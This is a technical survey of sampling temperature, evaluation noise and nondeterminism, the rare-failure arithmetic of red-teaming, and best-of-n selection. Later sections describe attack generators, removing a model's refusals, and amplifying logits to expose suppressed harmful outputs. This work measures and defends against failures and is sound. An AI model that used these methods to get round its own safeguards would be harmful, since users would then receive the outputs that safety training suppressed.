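Scores on open-ended tasks can vary more between samples. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle and found that differences between samples from the same model and prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variance in scores.

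*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that an evaluator who cares only about a fixed set of questions can ignore the variance between questions. With one sample per question, the standard error is then 1.1 points for the sharpened model and 3.2 points for the broad model.

Comparing two models on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, because some of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, the two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing them by question cuts the variance of the estimated difference between the models by a third.

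Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. The score becomes more repeatable, but it measures a different policy. If success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting T = 0 turns every rate above 50% into 100% and every rate below it into 0%. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the rates had run from one-third to 1, the average score would also have risen, from 67% to 75%.

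### What greedy and sampled scores have shown

In 2024, greedy decoding was the usual choice for mathematics and code, and Song and colleagues found that it generally gave higher scores. They compared it with sampling at T = 1 and no top-p cut, averaging 16 to 128 runs. These are some of their results on HumanEval, a programming test, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests that another model judges:

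| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 | 31.8 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 67.7 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 16.1 |

Qwen narrowly beat Llama on Arena-Hard with greedy decoding but lost to it with sampling. Multiple-choice scores changed much less between the two decoding methods. On AlpacaEval, a set of simpler requests, sampling usually scored slightly higher than greedy decoding.

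Song and colleagues also tested published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through DPO or similar methods.

On four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, the extra training lowered the standard deviation between runs. This is consistent with sharpening, but the starting model was already tuned, so this isn't a comparison between base and tuned models.

Some of the reported standard deviations are also too large for independent samples. On GSM8K's 1,319 right-or-wrong questions, independent sampling can't produce a standard deviation above 1.4 points, but the paper reports 2.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Either the runs differed in a way that affected many questions at once, or they covered fewer questions than the paper lists.

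Greedy decoding has since become a poor default for reasoning models, which can get stuck in loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0%.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics. One benchmark, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. Across the benchmarks, varying the temperature from 0 to 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better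 but less stable scores. They also re-tested models that others had trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of those built on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant improvement over it.

Small differences in score between temperatures are easy to over-interpret. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and concludes that moderate temperatures work best. The highest and lowest scores differ by 2.6 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of each score (about 3.7 points).

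Agents make many decisions in a row, so an early difference can change all the decisions after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on the 500 software tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, using two agent programs and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, and the best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

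The effect of temperature depended on the model. With one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. With the other program, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so it could solve many tasks that it didn't solve reliably.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent at the median level of noise, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures cover only the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks, so even 36 runs wouldn't show that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

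### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

A model's output often varies between runs at T = 0, although it should be the same every time. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared a coding model's first attempts in two runs at T = 0, and the result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks.

This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

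A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly change a model's logits. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines showed that the calculation gives the same result each time when the batch is the same, although many people had blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

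The company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company kept the order of additions the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

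Researchers who run models themselves face the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy results changed with the type and number of GPUs and with the batch size, and that 32-bit precision greatly reduced the variation. Turning off batching is another option, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues say in *LLM-42* that it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

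A sharpened model should have fewer near-ties, but in a long response rounding has more chances to change a token. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 100-token answer would have a 1% chance of diverging and a 20,000-token reasoning trace an 86% chance.

Making outputs identical helps other researchers reproduce a result, but it doesn't make the score more accurate, because a thousand copies of one response contain no more information than one. Reproducibility also doesn't require greedy decoding. If the order of additions is fixed, a researcher can reproduce sampled runs at T = 1 by reusing the random seeds.

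### Comparing base and tuned models

Comparing a base model and its tuned version at the same temperature can be unfair, because temperature affects them differently. In Yang and colleagues' MMLU test, the tuned Llama-3-70B led its base model by half a point at the settings that allowed the least randomness and by 12.4 points at those that allowed the most. The lead widened mostly because the base model was sensitive to the decoding settings, so the larger gap is weak evidence about which model has more knowledge.

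The alternative is to choose the best settings for each model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend doing this and then keeping the settings fixed across tasks. This approach measures what each model can do with a well-chosen decoder, whereas a shared temperature measures how both models behave with one particular decoder. An evaluator who wants to know what users will experience needs the deployed product's settings, which may differ from both.

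Reporting a model's best score across several decoding settings can also inflate its result by chance. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B scored 50% on AIME'24 at T = 0, 70% at T = 0.7, and 80% at T = 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8. The paper therefore reports the better of two temperatures for each starting model but always uses T = 0 for the further-trained versions, so only the starting models get two chances to score well. If the standard deviation between runs were 6 points, which is typical for AIME'24, taking the higher score from two equally good settings would add about 3.4 points on average.

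Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the settings on separate questions. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature depends more on k than on the difficulty of individual questions, so the two sets of questions don't need to match closely in difficulty. Reporting both models' scores over a range of temperatures would be even better because readers could see how much of the gap depends on the decoder.

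### When the distribution is the result

Some researchers use models to simulate survey respondents, aiming to reproduce how a population's answers divide. A sharpened model can get this division badly wrong. If people split 60–40 on a question and the model gives the majority answer a probability of 98%, a thousand simulated respondents will split about 980 to 20. Simulating more respondents would estimate the model's 98% more precisely but would not bring it closer to the population's 60%.

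The best temperature also depends on whether the goal is to match a population or to match individuals. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group would answer yes, and a model's probabilities match these shares exactly. Sampling at T = 1 gives the correct total of 60%, while greedy decoding gives 50% because it predicts yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second. But greedy decoding predicts 70% of individual answers correctly, compared with 60% for sampling.

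In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations*, Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on a survey in which 4,045 people rated their preference for electric cars from 0 to 100, then tested the models on held-out respondents. Adjusting the temperature let them trade off agreement with the population's distribution of answers against agreement with individual answers. Because the models had trained on this survey, the result is only weak evidence of how well an ordinary tuned model would simulate a survey.

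Sharpening can also distort the groups while leaving the total almost unchanged. This is what happens in the example if tuning cubes the odds of each answer:

| Share answering yes | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Sharpened model, T = 1 | 98% | 23% | 61% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The sharpened model estimates the total to within a point but nearly doubles the gap between the groups, so a researcher who checked only the total would miss the error.

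Raising the temperature to 3 would correct this example exactly, because tuning raised both groups' odds to the same power. Real tuning affects some prompts much more than others, so no single temperature is likely to correct a whole survey. Pavlovic and Poesio, in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, report that simple parameter adjustments can bring a model's outputs closer to human opinions on subjective tasks, but they warn against assuming that models reflect those opinions.

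A result that holds at several temperatures also doesn't show that the model's distribution of answers is realistic. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference between T = 0 and the recommended temperature for any of its eleven models. This gives more reason to trust the ranking of the models, but a model that gives one answer 98% of the time would pass the same check even if people were evenly divided.

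### What to record when the provider fixes the settings

Many commercial models no longer let customers set the temperature, so evaluators can't always use greedy decoding or match settings between models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from 205 models, but 33 offered no temperature control. The paper labels them "temperature_locked" in its data so that other researchers can exclude them. It also warns that a single wrong answer from one of these models may be due to chance.

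Evaluations differ in the sampling settings they use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used T = 1 for every model because some models accept no other value. *Failing to Explore* (2026) used T = 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 where it could and the provider's defaults elsewhere, so some of the differences between the models it compared may come from the settings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists the temperatures used in several creativity benchmarks, one of which doesn't document its temperature.

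"Default settings" is not enough of a description, because a provider can change its defaults or update the model behind a name. A useful report would record:

- the exact model and API versions, and the dates of the runs;
- every decoding setting in the request, and whether the API accepted, rejected or ignored it;
- the provider's documented defaults, or the fact that it doesn't publish them;
- the reasoning effort, the system prompt and the limit on output length;
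- the number of samples per question, and whether the score is an average, pass@k or pass^k;
- the standard error, and whether it applies to new questions or only to the ones tested.

Evaluators should also publish the result of every sample for every question. Other researchers could then calculate pass@k, separate the two kinds of variance and make paired comparisons, even after the provider has retired the model.

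## Red-teaming coverage and rare outputs

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful responses before its users do, using prompts they write themselves or have another model write. A harmful response proves that the failure can happen, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't. Failures in deployment may need a prompt that nobody tried, or may occur only once in many thousands of responses to a familiar prompt. A test has good coverage if it has a fair chance of sampling the behaviours that will appear in deployment. Preference fine-tuning can reduce coverage by making harmful responses rarer without necessarily making them impossible. It can also reduce coverage when a tuned model writes the test prompts, because such a model tends to repeat itself.

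### The arithmetic of rare outputs

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the harmful one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response of probability p at least once, a tester needs this many samples:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| | Greedy | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
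|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful response | 0 | 1.9 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 8.4 in 10,000 |
| Samples needed to see it once | never appears | about 1.5 million | about 30,000 | about 3,600 |
| Expected number per million requests | 0 | 2 | 100 | 840 |

A tester who samples at a temperature of 0.7 when the product runs at 1 will see the harmful response about 50 times less often than users do.

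By the same formula, if n samples contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation with no failures in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with any rate up to about 0.11%. Confirming 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 samples without a failure, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call the cost of such tests prohibitive.

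At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.11% would mean about 1,100 failures daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure probability in this way as a first approximation. This estimate assumes that requests are independent and conditions are fixed, which is doubtful when users retry refused requests.

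### Why a higher temperature is not a shortcut

In the table, testing at T = 1.3 needs about an eighth as many samples as testing at T = 1. But real behaviours span many tokens, and how much temperature changes their probability depends on where the unlikely choices fall. Suppose the harmful response needs four choices in a row, each with a 10% probability against a single alternative. Its probability at T = 1 is still 1 in 10,000, but at T = 1.3 it is 5.9 in 10,000 instead of 8.4, and at T = 0.7 it is 3.0 in a million instead of 1.9. On a prompt where the harmful response consists of the model's most likely tokens, lowering the temperature makes it more common.

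Testing at a high temperature also produces failures that users are unlikely to see. Some will contain tokens that hardly ever appear at the deployed setting, and some harmful answers will become incoherent before they are useful to anyone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes incoherent responses that repeated words from the request but contained no refusal phrase, so a scorer that looks for refusal phrases would count them as safety failures. High-temperature sampling can suggest where to look, but testers then have to measure the failure rate again at the deployed temperature. Many commercial models no longer accept a custom temperature, but where users can choose the settings, testers need to cover more than the default, because a change in decoding alone can weaken a model's refusals.

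### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary at ordinary settings. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label differed across the five seeds.

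| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Part of the variation at T = 0 comes from rounding on the server, and part comes from the judge. For Qwen2.5, 81 requests changed label at T = 0, and for at least nine of them the judge gave different labels to five identical responses. Using three labels also inflates the figures. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

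Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. This applied to 89% of requests for copyrighted text, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore concerns requests whose harmfulness is debatable.

Full compliance was least common at T = 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests this may reflect less coherent responses rather than safer behaviour.

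He recommends one sample per request at T = 0 and more at higher temperatures. With Llama, a single sample matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. This is good advice for finding a model's usual response, but not rare ones. A request with four refusals and one harmful answer has "refusal" as its majority label, so an evaluator could match every majority label and miss every occasional failure. Even with all 20 runs, an evaluator would reliably catch only failures with a probability of about 14% or more.

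Testers find failures on more requests as they sample more responses to each one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B without a safety prompt on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Sampling 25 responses per request instead of five raised the number of requests with at least one failure from 36 to 57, while the share of failing responses stayed at about 6%.

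### Suppressed or removed

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five tuned models the same 313 requests, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at T = 1. They counted the requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | Greedy, one response | T = 1, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
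| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would, on average, mark 63% of requests that drew only safe responses as failures. Olmo's low figure limits this concern somewhat, because if the judge's error rate were the same for every model and request, it could be no higher than about 1 in 50,000, far too low to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. The error rate could still differ between models, since they phrase refusals differently.

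These results fit the formula for the RLHF optimum, under which a disfavoured response becomes rare but keeps some probability. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1% in the reference model and scores one point lower than a refusal. At β = 0.1, the optimum reduces its probability to about 1 in 2.2 million, and a tester would need about 6.5 million samples to see it. The model could still produce the response, and might do so more often on a prompt where the reward gap is smaller. Sharpening that simply favours the most likely response can hide a behaviour in the same way.

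A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so calling a behaviour "removed" can't mean that it is impossible. One reasonable test is whether its probability stays low under ordinary changes to the prompt. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each. The estimates often moved by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the riskiest rewording, which shows that training had suppressed the behaviour on the original wording without removing it.

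Testers can also disable the model's refusals to check whether it still has the ability. If training had erased the relevant knowledge, the modified model would answer badly or not at all. If it answers competently, the original model could still produce the answer but its refusals blocked it. Reversing the whole fine-tune is less informative, since that recovers the earlier model whatever the fine-tune did. It is more useful to measure how much of the fine-tune must be reversed before the behaviour becomes common.

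Training can also introduce a rare behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares OLMo 2 1B before and after RLVR on a mildly harmful request. The earlier model refused in all 50,000 samples, but the later one complied about once in 100. Goodfire's method adds a multiple of the change in logits to the trained model's logits, which exaggerates the effects of training. With 5% of the RLVR run complete, ordinary sampling produced no compliant responses in 50,000 attempts, while the amplified model complied once in 25. Goodfire notes that amplification detects a behaviour but overstates how common it is.

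### Estimating a rate from a less safe model

Importance sampling turns such detection into an estimate of the true rate. Angell and colleagues sample k responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the real model is to write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ_i h(y_i) · p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here p and q are the probabilities of response y_i under the real and unsafe models, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe model gives 100 harmful responses in 500 samples, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling from the real model would need about 30,000 responses to be fairly sure of seeing a harmful one.

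In tests on the five models, the estimates mostly matched direct counts from 10,000 samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But those counts can't check estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and the paper reports some as low as 5 in a trillion. For agents that can act in the world, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, and that severe ones may be dangerous even in a test.

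Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from a trend instead of using weights. They mix the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses, measure how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend back to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the mixing weight when the rate was below 50%. The "30×" refers to classifying requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 samples, which is easier than estimating each rate exactly.

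A commenter on their post described a way the method can fail. Suppose the unsafe model insults users with one word, while the real model uses another word ten times as often as that one. The trend follows only the first word, so the estimate is about 11 times too low. Importance sampling has a similar weakness, because a small sample from the unsafe model may contain none of the real model's typical failures.

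ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, needs only two versions of a model, one from before safety fine-tuning and one from after. It mixes their logits as in decoding-time realignment, but gives the fine-tuned version a negative weight. This moves the logits beyond those of the earlier version, in the direction opposite to the change made by fine-tuning.

Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens safely. A failure is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 samples, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model usually failed, so direct testing couldn't show whether the fine-tune had helped. ALE works as follows:

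1. It samples without labels at a range of weights and uses the distance from the original model to find a point where failures should be common but not yet nearly universal. Here the fine-tuned model's weight was −4.5.
2. It labels one batch at that point. In the example, 124 of 1,024 completions failed, or 12%.
3. For each failure, it computes how quickly that completion's log-probability changes with the weight. The average over the failures is the slope of the log failure rate.
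4. It follows that slope back to the fine-tuned model, whose weight is 1.

With an illustrative slope of 1.7 per unit of weight, the rate would fall by a factor of e^(1.7 × 5.5), or about 11,500, to roughly 1 in 95,000. The straight line is an assumption, but 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of rates measured directly. For versions of Qwen3-8B, ALE estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled responses.

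All three methods need token probabilities from two versions of a model. Developers have these, but outside testers of most commercial models don't.

### Forecasting over prompts

A rate measured on one prompt doesn't account for which prompts users will send. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined low probability estimation as estimating the chance that a prompt drawn at random from a specified distribution leads to a particular output, when that chance is too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

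They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, using greedy decoding so that all the randomness came from the prompts. The target was a single token with a true probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured that probability with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each method up to 65,536 model calls.

Importance sampling worked best. It searches for prompts that trigger the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The alternative splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the alternative because it doesn't need to find a triggering prompt. A search would be unlikely to find a failure that depended on something like a password, but it might still be possible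 to estimate the failure's probability.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often failed to find any trigger for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Recombination tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Their own method moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities, so five stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in 100,000. It was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit, recombination's upward bias became an advantage. All of this work concerns single tokens from very small models, which is far from the case of a large model writing a harmful plan over several pages.

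Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they forecast the highest value among n queries, Q(n), from a much smaller test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ a ln n + b

so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If the pattern holds, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%. A developer could therefore expect trouble without having seen a single failure.

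Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in test sets of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For queries seeking dangerous information, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling whole responses took too much computation. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace that measure.

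The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. OpenAI comes closer to meeting this assumption by taking recent user conversations, removing the last response and having a new model generate a replacement. Its paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, splits coverage into simulating enough conversations and having auditors who can recognize the misbehaviour in them. For GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of the categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, according to the researchers' forum post. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the method still can't measure events too rare to appear in the simulated conversations.

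Their alternative, RareTrap, also works in stages but needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It generates prompts from random numbers and moves towards those that cause increasingly long or repetitive output. It has estimated the probability of such output with as few as 200 queries. These estimates are useful for comparing models, but they poorly predict how often real users would see the problem because the prompts are artificial.

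### When the test writer repeats itself

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Jones and colleagues' queries, 100,000 for each question, at T = 1 and all from one instruction. A forecast based on such queries covers only the kinds that the generator writes. Suppose ten kinds of prompt could each expose a different failure, and a sharpened generator writes one kind 91% of the time and the others 1% each. In 100 prompts, it has a 37% chance of missing any given rare kind. A generator that wrote all ten kinds equally often would almost certainly produce every one.

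Training the generator to succeed makes the problem worse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write attacks, rewarding it only for success, while a smaller model learned to resist them. After 24 updates, the attacker's success rate was still rising, but its attacks kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety within each type of request. A team that tracked only the success rate would have thought testing was improving.

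In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause of the attacker's loss of variety and found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, so each update favoured similar attacks. Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. At the twelfth iteration, the attacker kept 89% of its variety when the defender was also learning, compared with 50% against a fixed defender.

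The usual remedy is to reward diversity. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2024) reward the generator for novelty as well as success and add an entropy bonus. They measure variety among prompts that pass a harm threshold, so harmless but unusual prompts don't improve the score. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts can lose their effect as training continues.

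Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate choosing a goal from finding a prompt that achieves it. They first assemble a varied set of goals, each with its own success criteria, and then train the generator to meet whichever goal it receives. Repeating one successful prompt no longer earns a reward on every goal. Coverage then depends on the list of goals, which people can read and extend before training.

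Training for variety may lower a generator's success rate against the model used in training but raise it elsewhere. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded a Qwen3-8B generator for prompts unlike a reference set. Its success rate fell slightly on the kinds of task it had trained on and rose on others, though with some settings the extra reward made training collapse for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The gain on unfamiliar tasks matters more for coverage, because the failures testers have missed are not the ones they trained the generator to find.

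## Best-of-n selection and oversight

Testing can't find every rare failure, so developers may also check responses as the model produces them. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses to one prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the highest-rated response. The scorer can be a reward model, a set of unit tests or a human reviewer. It may also reject all n responses as a safeguard. Selection helps only if the responses differ in ways that matter, and preference fine-tuning makes them more alike.

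### What selection does to the distribution

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact result when no two responses have the same score. Best-of-n returns response y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Here F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

In the earlier three-answer example, the reference probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, in order of falling reward. With n = 4, the worst answer is selected only if all four samples are that answer, which happens 0.16% of the time. The middle answer is selected 6.1% of the time and the best 93.8%. RLHF with β = 0.25 gave similar probabilities of 0.7%, 7.5% and 91.9%. But best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.98 would give the same probabilities as rewards of 1, 0.5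 and 0.

The usual figure for the KL divergence between the selected responses and the original model is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of samples it outscores. The rank of a single sample is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence of best-of-n selection from ordinary sampling is therefore the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over selected responses. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 nats at n = 16.

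Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though it is accurate when the n samples rarely repeat each other. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For a sharpened model, the formula can be far too high. If a tuned model already gives 98% probability to the highest-scoring response, selection can't move the distribution by more than 0.02 nats, so a developer who reported 1.84 nats would greatly overstate the change.

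### The gain depends on the spread of scores

If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n samples is on average e_n · σ above the mean, where e_n depends only on n.

| n | e_n | KL cost, at most (nats) | Chance of beating one fresh sample, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

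The last column is n/(n + 1), another bound from Beirami and colleagues.

Halving the spread σ halves the gain, and matching the original gain from 16 samples would then take roughly 3,000 samples.

Tuning also raises the average score, which usually matters more. Suppose the base model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tuned model's scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The tuned model leads by 1.5 points with one sample and by 2.38 to 1.77 with 16. The base model catches up only at about 450 samples.

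### Candidates that share a flaw

Suppose two models write database queries for websites, and half of each model's queries have a security hole that lets visitors run their own commands. The broad model leaves the hole half the time on every task. The sharpened model leaves it 98% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% of the time on the rest. For each task, a reviewer who always recognizes the hole picks one of 16 candidate queries.

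With the broad model, all 16 candidates have the hole in only about one in 65,000 tasks. With the sharpened model, all 16 have it in 72% of the harder tasks, or 36% of all tasks. The two models have the same error rate when sampled once, but selection almost eliminates the error for the broad model and leaves most of it for the sharpened one.

On those tasks, the 16 candidates might differ only in variable names and comments. A scorer that must pick one will pick the tidiest insecure query. Ranking the candidates can't show that all of them are unacceptable, so a safeguard also needs a minimum standard and the option to return nothing. Even then, the sharpened model needs an average of 50 attempts to produce one safe query for a harder task.

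Similar candidates are also harder to rank. Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models were most accurate when people had judged one response significantly better than the other, and less accurate as the responses grew more alike. Human raters also agreed less on similar pairs.

### Choosing a temperature for many samples

Raising the temperature usually lowers the average score but widens the spread. Suppose it lowers the average by 0.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1. A single sample then scores worse on average, the best of four is about as good as before, and the best of 16 improves by 0.38. The best temperature therefore tends to rise with n.

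In 2023, Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 responses per prompt from Llama 2 chat models at several temperatures and plotted the highest reward-model score. After RLHF, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples rose to between 1.2 and 1.3. They concluded that developers with limited compute have to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

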